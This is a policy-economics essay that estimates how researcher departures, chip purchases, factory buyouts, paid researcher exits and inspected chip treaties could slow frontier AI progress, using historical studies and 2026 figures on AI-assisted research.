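No study has measured what happens to AI when researchers withdraw, but economists have studied sudden losses of scientists in other fields. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some science departments lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody. A decade later, Allied bombing destroyed some university buildings and spared others.

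*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) used these events to compare the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. Departments recovered from the bombing, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less in 1980.

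These results suggest that people are harder to replace than equipment. However, the results are for individual departments, and many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so science as a whole lost less than those departments did. Physics and chemistry in the 1930s also needed far less equipment than frontier AI does today.

Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) followed some of these scientists in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*. They compared US patents in the fields of émigré chemists with those in the fields of other German chemists, and found that patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Because émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow, the study also used the fields of all dismissed chemists, including those who did not go to the United States, and again found a substantial increase.

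The rise came mainly from new researchers entering the émigrés' fields, while inventors already there did not become more productive. Researchers who leave one place may therefore enlarge the field elsewhere by attracting others, as Anthropic's founders did.

A limit on hiring can also move research. The H-1B is the main temporary US visa for skilled workers. In the 2004 fiscal year, the annual cap on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Companies had never reached the higher cap. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2019) examines how 2,263 US multinationals responded. US multinationals carry out 80 percent of US domestic research and development, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring*.

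Glennon compared companies that had relied heavily on the visas with companies that had not applied for any. Before the cut, employment at the two groups' foreign offices had followed similar trends. Afterwards, the heavily dependent companies increased their foreign employment by 27 percent more than the others, and the gap widened as the cap became more restrictive. Research staff abroad also increased.

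In a second test, Glennon used the lotteries that allocated visas for the 2008 and 2009 fiscal years. Companies that lost the lotteries also expanded abroad, mostly in Canada, India and China. *How Restricting Skilled Immigration Could Spur Offshoring*, a summary of an interview with Glennon, adds that the foreign offices produced substantially more patents.

The 27 percent is a difference between two groups of companies, so it does not show what share of the blocked jobs moved abroad. The American Bazaar cites an estimate of that share from an earlier version of the study, which found that companies created 0.3 jobs abroad for each H-1B position they could not fill. That figure leaves out workers who found jobs with other employers abroad. The share could be higher for AI because the leading US developers already have research offices in London and other foreign cities.

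Death is the only clean case of removing a researcher, since a dead scientist cannot join a competitor. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading figure survived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field. Other researchers published about 8 percent more, and within about five years they had offset the whole decline. The newcomers' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited.

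Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person is alive. Leading researchers may therefore discourage other people's ideas while producing their own, in which case the field loses less than their own output when they leave. This suggests that removing a few famous people would be a weak way to slow AI.

The analogy is limited because an outsider in the life sciences could apply for the same public grants as everyone else, while a newcomer to frontier AI needs access to thousands of chips. Five years is also a long time when the leading developers are weeks apart.

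### How research depends on people and compute

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, so losing people and losing chips both slow research. A simple way to combine the two is a production function, which relates inputs to output. Let R be the speed at which a developer improves its methods, L its research labour, and C the compute it uses for experiments:

R = L^0.5 · C^0.5

Doubling both compute and labour doubles the speed of research, while doubling only one raises it by a factor of √2, about 1.4. If compute falls to a fifth and labour stays the same, research becomes √5 ≈ 2.2 times slower. Chip limits, such as those on China, therefore also slow the search for more efficient methods.

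Research labour does not grow in proportion to the number of researchers, because people in larger teams duplicate work and spend more time coordinating. One rough assumption is that it grows with the square root of their number N. If s is how fast each person works, then

L = s · N^0.5, so R = s^0.5 · N^0.25 · C^0.5

If nobody replaces the researchers who leave a developer, R falls by 2.6 percent when a tenth leave and by 16 percent when half leave. AI progress comes partly from better methods and partly from growth in training compute. If each contributes half, losing half of the researchers slows overall progress by about 8 percent, or roughly one month per year.

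This estimate assumes that all researchers are equally productive. If the people who left had done most of the valuable work, so that L itself fell by half, research would slow by 29 percent and the developer would lose almost two months per year. The estimate also leaves out the confusion that follows when half a company resigns.

The formula also shows what happens when researchers change employers. Suppose a tenth of the leader's researchers move to a competitor of the same size that is one week behind, and each company's compute stays the same.

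The leader's overall progress slows by 1.3 percent and the competitor's speeds up by 1.2 percent, so the competitor catches up after about nine months. At that point the frontier is four days behind where it would have been. About ten months later the frontier is back on its old path, and it then moves ahead of it. Moving researchers between two closely matched developers therefore hardly changes the frontier.

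The function's assumption that more of one input can always make up for less of the other is a bigger uncertainty than its exponents. If the exponent on compute were 0.45 instead of 0.5, a fivefold cut in compute would cause a 2.1-fold slowdown instead of a 2.2-fold one.

If each experiment instead needs fixed amounts of researchers' labor and compute, then R = min(L, C) in suitable units. When compute is the scarcer input, cutting it to a fifth also cuts research to a fifth, and losing some researchers has no effect. Bryan Catanzaro's remark that even Nvidia's own research teams were short of chips suggests that at least some groups were closer to this case in 2026.

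### Disputes about current research speed

AI has begun to supply some of the labour in this formula. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying the effect at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

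Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Outsiders cannot check the explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers.

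Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. If training compute grows at its old rate, all of the extra progress has to come from better methods. If methods previously supplied between half and two thirds of progress, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. With an exponent of 0.5 on labour, the required increase in labour is the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

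Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, adds that new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace may therefore now take about 10 times the labour. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. By the formula above, a developer would need 100 times as many researchers to get the same effect by hiring. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have been enough.

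Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain (measured in logarithms). That share of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

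Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, and his argument depends on that inference. If he is right, limits on research compute would slow AI more than METR's figures suggest, which he considers a point in favour of such limits.

### When AI does the research

The effect of withdrawing researchers depends increasingly on how much of their work AI agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures this inside the company. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI points out that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents explain only part of the increase.

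Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 percent of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' judgement about what to work on. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

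OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 percent. This may mean that 60 percent of a team with agents would get as much done as the full team without agents. If so, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, or 1.3 times under the square-root assumption. Both figures are far below the tenfold speedup that Cotra infers for Anthropic. The companies differ, and some respondents may have understood the question differently, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on at least one of the estimates.

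Agents could change the value of a human researcher in different ways. If they multiply each researcher's output, losing a tenth of the staff reduces total output by the same percentage as before. OpenAI's current use looks partly like this. More than two thirds of its researchers had at least four agents running at once at the peak of an average day. A lab loses more work when someone who chooses the experiments for four agents leaves than it did when someone running one experiment alone left.

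If agents can instead work without direction, a researcher's departure hardly affects the company. The table shows the slowdown in research calculated from the formula above. The middle row counts agents as additional workers who make up nine tenths of the total.

| What agents do | A tenth of researchers leave | Half leave |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each researcher's work | 2.6% | 16% |
| Do nine tenths of the work on their own | 0.3% | 1.3% |
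| Do all the work | 0% | 0% |

The same developer may move from the top row to the bottom one over time. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

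Agents also let an employer replace people faster. Training a new researcher takes years, but a company with enough chips can start more agents the same day, so the supply of research labour then depends on the supply of compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

That makes compute limits more powerful. When agents do all the research, a fivefold cut in compute leaves a fifth as many of them as well as a fifth of the compute for experiments. With N proportional to C, the formula gives

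R ∝ C^0.25 · C^0.5 = C^0.75

and research becomes 5^0.75 ≈ 3.3 times slower, compared with 2.2 times when people do the work. A campaign to persuade researchers to quit would therefore have its greatest effect before this point, while agents still need people to choose their experiments.

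## Buying chips, factories or researchers out of the market

A *buyout* pays researchers, or the owner of a chip or a factory, to keep an input out of use, whereas a campaign that asks researchers to quit relies on persuasion. The seller need not share the buyer's worries about AI, and the buyer needs no legal power over the seller. As far as is publicly known, nobody has bought AI chips or chip factories on a large scale to slow AI. The theory behind buyouts was developed for coal, and the best-known attempt at one involved oil.

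### Buying the coal that is barely worth mining

Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, models a coalition of countries that want less fossil fuel burned, while all other countries ignore the harm. If the coalition limits its own mining or burning, the world price changes and outsiders mine or burn more. Harstad adds an earlier stage in which countries can trade deposits, each with a known amount of fuel and a known extraction cost.

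In an example with invented numbers, coal sells for $50 a ton. It would sell for $60 if the coalition cut its own output as far as it wants to. Each ton burned does the coalition $20 of harm.

A foreign deposit that costs $58 a ton to mine would earn its owner $2 a ton at the new price. The coalition avoids $20 of harm for each ton left in the ground, so any payment between $2 and $20 a ton leaves both sides better off. A deposit that costs $30 a ton to mine would earn its owner $30 a ton, which is more than the harm, so the coalition leaves it alone. The coalition therefore buys every foreign deposit that costs between $40 and $60 a ton to mine.

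Outsiders are left with coal that costs less than $40 to mine, which they already mine, and coal that costs more than $60. When the coalition cuts its own output and the price rises from $50 to $60, outsiders therefore have no new coal worth mining. In the leakage formula, the slope of foreign supply S′ is zero, so leakage is zero too. The coalition then has no need to limit its own consumption, so it also avoids the leakage that such limits cause.

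The coalition has to buy more than the coal that outsiders are mining today. Deposits that cost between $50 and $60 a ton to mine are idle at the old price, but the coalition's own cut would make them profitable. If costs are spread evenly over the range, owners require an average of $10 a ton.

The result depends on several assumptions, and Harstad discusses what happens when they fail. Countries may search harder for new deposits because the price is higher or because they hope to sell what they find. They may also invest too much in cheaper mining. The coalition has a reason to put off paying, and a government that has sold a deposit on its territory has a reason to seize it back. Harstad suggests that the coalition could lease the deposit where seizure is a threat, paying the owner not to mine it now.

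Getting countries to join a climate coalition is also difficult, because members pay outsiders. In a simple version of the model with identical countries, only three join when nobody can trade fuel deposits. With trade, only two join if the coalition must compensate each outside country for all its losses, but every country may join if the coalition compensates only the fuel producers and demand responds less to price than supply does.

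### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil untouched under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid it $3.6 billion. That was half the revenue it expected to lose, according to Americas Quarterly. A United Nations Development Programme trust fund began collecting the money in August 2010, according to a document published by the Convention on Biological Diversity. Harstad told Mongabay (2012) that the coal analysis had strengthened his belief in such projects.

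The price was low, at $9 for each of the 400 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions Ecuador expected the plan to prevent, or a little over $4 a barrel. If only 43 percent of that saving remained after leakage, the average in the oil estimates, the cost would have been about $21 for each ton actually prevented.

Donors gave $13 million, less than half a percent of the target, and pledged another $116 million. Ecuador Times' *Yasuni initiative raised about $336,77 million* (2013) reported a much higher total in April, which presumably included money that never reached the fund. In August 2013, President Rafael Correa dissolved the scheme, saying "We weren't asking for charity" (PBS, 2013), and opened the area to drilling.

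Production began in 2016. In August 2023, about 59 percent of voters in a national referendum chose to stop it, although foreign donors had declined to pay Ecuador to keep the oil in the ground. The government slowly began closing wells the following year.

Harstad's coalition acts as a single buyer, whereas Ecuador was asking separate governments for donations, and each would have gained from the lower emissions whether it paid or not. The value of the oil had also risen since the offer. Correa put it at $18 billion in 2013, $11 billion more than the original estimate, so the $3.6 billion would have covered only a fifth of the revenue. A seller paid a fixed sum has more reason to break the deal as the price of the input rises, and AI chips have been scarce enough for that to matter.

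### Buying chips or buying factories

The economist Bryan Caplan suggested, in *The Stockpile Solution*, that a government could buy large amounts of fossil fuel and hold them forever. He pointed out that producers would have no reason to resist, because the government would pay for everything it received. He treated this as Harstad's idea, but Harstad proposes buying deposits instead, a difference that matters a great deal for chips.

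Suppose someone buys q finished chips and locks them away. The purchase adds to demand, so the market clears when

S(p) = D(p) + q

Subtracting q from both sides gives S(p) − q = D(p), the same equation as for removing supply, so leakage is again η/(η − ε). Chipmakers are glad to cooperate because the buyer pays them to produce, and the higher price also gives them a reason to expand.

A buyer who closes factories changes the supply curve itself. If Sᵣ(p) is what the remaining makers supply at each price, then

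L = Sᵣ′(p) / (Sᵣ′(p) − D′(p))

Leakage falls towards zero only if the buyer also acquires the ability to expand production. Shutting one running factory while everyone else remains free to build leads to the same leakage as buying that factory's chips.

The table uses the illustrative chip market from the first section, with ten million chips a year and a demand elasticity of −0.6. The buyer wants to cut the number of new chips in use by 100,000 a year.

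| What the buyer does | Supply elasticity of those still producing | Leakage | Chips it must remove each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys finished chips while factories are full | 0.1 | 14% | 117,000 |
| Buys finished chips once makers can expand | 2 | 77% | 433,000 |
| Closes factories and nine tenths of the ability to expand | 0.2 | 25% | 133,000 |
| Closes factories and all of the ability to expand | 0 | 0% | 100,000 |

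Buying finished chips works reasonably well at first, because the chip shortage should keep leakage low until about 2028. But the purchases help end the shortage. Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), and a large customer that promised to buy for years would give suppliers one more reason to build.

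Buying existing factories does not have quite the same effect as buying coal deposits, because the number of deposits is fixed but more factories can be built. Harstad treats the search for new deposits as a complication, but its equivalent for chips, building new factories, is the normal case. The closest counterpart to a deposit that is barely worth mining is a place in the order book of ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. No one can add much advanced capacity without these machines. A buyer who bought ASML's future output and never installed it would stop most expansion while leaving today's factories running. ASML's sales in 2025 were about €33 billion, less than a tenth of what Nvidia now sells in a year.

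That purchase would also leak if ASML used the money to build more machines, so the buyer would have to pay ASML to produce fewer. China would still make chips with its older equipment.

### What a tenth of a year's chips would cost

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. That is a rate of $430 billion a year, so buying a tenth of a year's output would cost about $43 billion.

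Nvidia does not make all AI chips, so its share must be estimated. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centers, including sites under construction, had capacity for about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's deployed compute. The world total was therefore about 44 million.

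That total compute capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The pace has been fairly steady, with the amount added each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world adds roughly 12 million H100-equivalents in a quarter. Google's own chips, which Broadcom ships, supplied two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, or about a sixth of that amount (Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

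If Nvidia made the rest, and Google's chips cost as much for the same work, a tenth of all new AI compute would cost about $52 billion a year. But Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, up from $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If data center sales grow as fast over the next year as they did over the last, a tenth would cost about $84 billion. The purchase would also raise the price, by about 14 percent with the low elasticities above.

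To convert this into time, let G be the yearly growth factor of installed compute and f the share of new chips that the buyer takes. Over one year the stock would have grown from 1 to G, and it now reaches only G − f(G − 1). The delay in months is

d = 12 · log(G / (G − f(G − 1))) / log(G)

With G = 2.6 and f = 0.1, the stock reaches 2.44 instead of 2.6, and the delay is 0.8 months. Each month of delay therefore costs between $65 billion and $105 billion.

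The delay to AI progress is shorter, because developers also improve their methods. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the illustrative rate used in the section on export controls, a 6 percent shortage of chips delays progress by about ten days.

The delay from buying and storing chips shrinks as the chips age. The world's stock keeps growing and newer chips do more work, so a single purchase soon becomes a tiny share of the total. To preserve the effect, a buyer has to buy a tenth of production every year, at a price that rises with the market.

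| Time since purchases began | Delay if the buyer purchases only in the first year | Delay if it purchases every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 2 years | 0.3 months | 1.1 months |
| 3 years | 0.1 months | 1.2 months |

Even permanent purchases would never delay total compute by more than 1.3 months, and that limit leaves out leakage. If other makers eventually replaced 77 percent of the chips, the limit would fall to about nine days. The buyer would not need to guard the stockpile for long, since ageing chips would add little compute after a few years even if they were stolen or resold.

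The estimated first-year delay of 24 days assumes that every chip in storage would otherwise have been in use. Sellers will offer the chips they need least, such as the small clusters that were unsold in November 2026. If a quarter of the chips would have been idle anyway, the delay drops to 18 days.

The effect on the frontier may be even smaller. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers do not use much of the world's compute. When chip prices rise, the customers who value chips least drop out first, and OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to be among them. To slow the frontier, the buyer would have to outbid these companies for the large clusters they want.

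Paying TSMC to idle the production lines, instead of buying the chips, could cost far more than TSMC earns from making them. Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue as gross profit, so the chips in a $43 billion purchase cost it about $11 billion to make, and TSMC receives only part of that. But Nvidia would lose $32 billion in gross profit if the chips weren't made, so it could afford to offer TSMC far more than $11 billion to keep the lines running. In a voluntary sale, the buyer would have to beat that offer. Paying Nvidia to order fewer chips would not help either, because TSMC would give the free capacity to the next customer in its queue.

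### Dismantling the chip supply chain

In April 2026 David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He wants governments to compensate the companies forced to close and to buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Other programmes would keep people from rebuilding the industry, and might involve monitoring those who had worked in it.

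The argument depends on there being only a few important suppliers. ASML's machines need lenses from the German company Zeiss, and most of the high-quality silicon comes from one mining district in North Carolina. These suppliers and TSMC are all in the United States or in countries friendly to it. Krueger adds that Chinese efforts to copy TSMC have failed because no single employee there knows how to make the chips.

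Krueger also sees the plan as a way to protect privacy. If powerful AI becomes cheap to build, governments may use mass surveillance to find out who is building it. Data centers are hard to hide, so removing the chips would require much less intrusion. He stresses that the plan becomes less effective with time. The growth figures support this, because at 2.6-fold annual growth, the 44 million H100-equivalents of July 2026 would become about 115 million a year later.

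Closing factories alone would leave all existing chips in use. Effective compute is growing tenfold a year, and the number of chips contributes a factor of 2.6, so a complete stop in production would remove only about two fifths of that growth. The rest would come from better methods, which also depend partly on compute. Old chips would also keep their value, because nobody could replace them with better ones. A plan to dismantle the supply chain therefore has to include the chips already in data centers.

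Nvidia earns profits at a rate of $261 billion a year. A government that bought the company for 20 times that sum would spend $5.2 trillion, about three quarters of what the US federal government spends in a year, before compensating TSMC, ASML or the data center owners. A law could set a lower price, but the owners would fight it in court. TSMC also makes processors for phones and cars, so governments would have to close only some of its production lines and check that the rest did not make AI chips.

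A single chipmaker that refused to sell could undo much of the effort. Krueger estimates that Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC. Either could take TSMC's customers if it held out. If all the other chipmakers sold, the last one would have the whole market's demand to itself and could charge a very high price.

Governments can refuse too. Taiwan depends on TSMC for much of its economy and regards it as a reason for other countries to defend the island. Krueger thinks the United States would be the hardest country to persuade, because it is far ahead and racing to build superintelligent AI. If China refused while the others complied, it would not start from a strong position. Epoch AI estimates that China's Horinger data center, which runs on Huawei chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. But once China had caught up, it could set the frontier with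 much less compute, because it would have no American competition.

### Asking chipmakers to stop

An older version of the idea involves no payment. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, an online forum post, describes a scenario in which the heads of TSMC, Nvidia and AMD act against their business interests and production falls by 95 percent for a few years. Its guess is that the world might gain a few months or a year.

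The guess was reasonable, given the figures above. If production fell by 95 percent for two years, installed compute would grow to 1.29 times its starting level instead of 6.8 times. That would delay total compute by about 21 months, and effective compute by about nine months if methods kept improving at their old pace.

A reply to the post objects that Nvidia would have to stop functioning as a business. Any company that refused would benefit greatly, and it might be the one least interested in safety. Compensation deals with the first problem but strengthens the incentive to refuse, because the price of chips rises as more companies accept.

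The same reply raises the possibility that cryptocurrency mining, which once used many of the same chips, could absorb most of the world's computing power. This might delay AI by making hardware scarce, or speed it up by strengthening the incentive to design faster chips. Mining would then have the same effect as buying up finished chips, and its long-run effect would be just as uncertain.

### Gathering chips under supervision

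Treaty drafts would put chips under inspection instead of destroying them. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, published a draft under which countries would move all chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities that inspectors could monitor. Such plans usually include compensation for the owners.

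Supervising chips costs less than destroying them, because owners lose only the prohibited uses and can still run existing models and do other permitted work. The price of buying all the chips is an upper limit on the cost. If Nvidia's quarterly revenue came from selling about 10 million H100-equivalents, each sold for about $11,000, and replacing the world's stock as of July 2026 would cost roughly $480 billion. Many owners paid more for their chips when they were new.

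The concentration of AI compute in two countries makes the task easier. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so an agreement between their governments would cover more than four fifths of it. However, the 60 or so largest sites hold only about a quarter of the world's compute, so inspectors would also have to find clusters in thousands of smaller buildings, including companies with only a few servers in a back room.

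Because the chips stay intact, governments can release them at once if the danger passes. But a government that leaves the treaty can seize the chips on its territory and resume training the same week, as Harstad's seller might nationalise a deposit. The United States has the most chips, so it would gain the most from doing this. If the chips were destroyed instead, replacing them would take years.

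### Paying researchers to stop

Money could also keep researchers out of AI. Some employers already pay departing staff not to work for competitors, for their own purposes. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind in Britain had barred some staff from doing so for up to a year while continuing to pay them.

In theory, paying researchers to stop would cost far less than buying up chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading developers employ 4,000 researchers in total and half accept $3 million a year to stop. That would cost $6 billion a year. By the formula in the previous section, losing half of its researchers would slow a developer by about a month a year if nobody replaced them. By the estimates above, delaying effective compute by a month through chip purchases would cost more than $150 billion.

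The difference is so large mainly because of the condition that nobody replaces the researchers who leave. Developers would hire replacements, and the replaceability argument applies as much to researchers who leave for money as to those who leave on principle. People already planning to retire or change careers would accept the fund's money first, and paying them would achieve nothing. The best researchers would cost far more than the average. Payments would also encourage people to enter the field, since a job at a leading developer would come with the chance of being paid to leave. Countries in Harstad's model search for coal for the same reason, hoping to sell it.

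Governments have paid scientists to stay away from dangerous work before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists, and about a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

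That programme had an easier task, however. Many of its scientists had lost most of their income, so a modest grant could compete with any other offer. It also gave them research to do. A fund for AI researchers would have to persuade people whose current employers pay them millions to stop working or move to another field.

Enforcement would be difficult because nobody can see whether a researcher is still advising a former colleague. California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, also voids most contracts that bar people from practising their profession. A fund could work around this by paying researchers monthly for as long as they stayed out of the field, similar to the leasing Harstad suggests for deposits. It would then have to match AI developers' offers every year.
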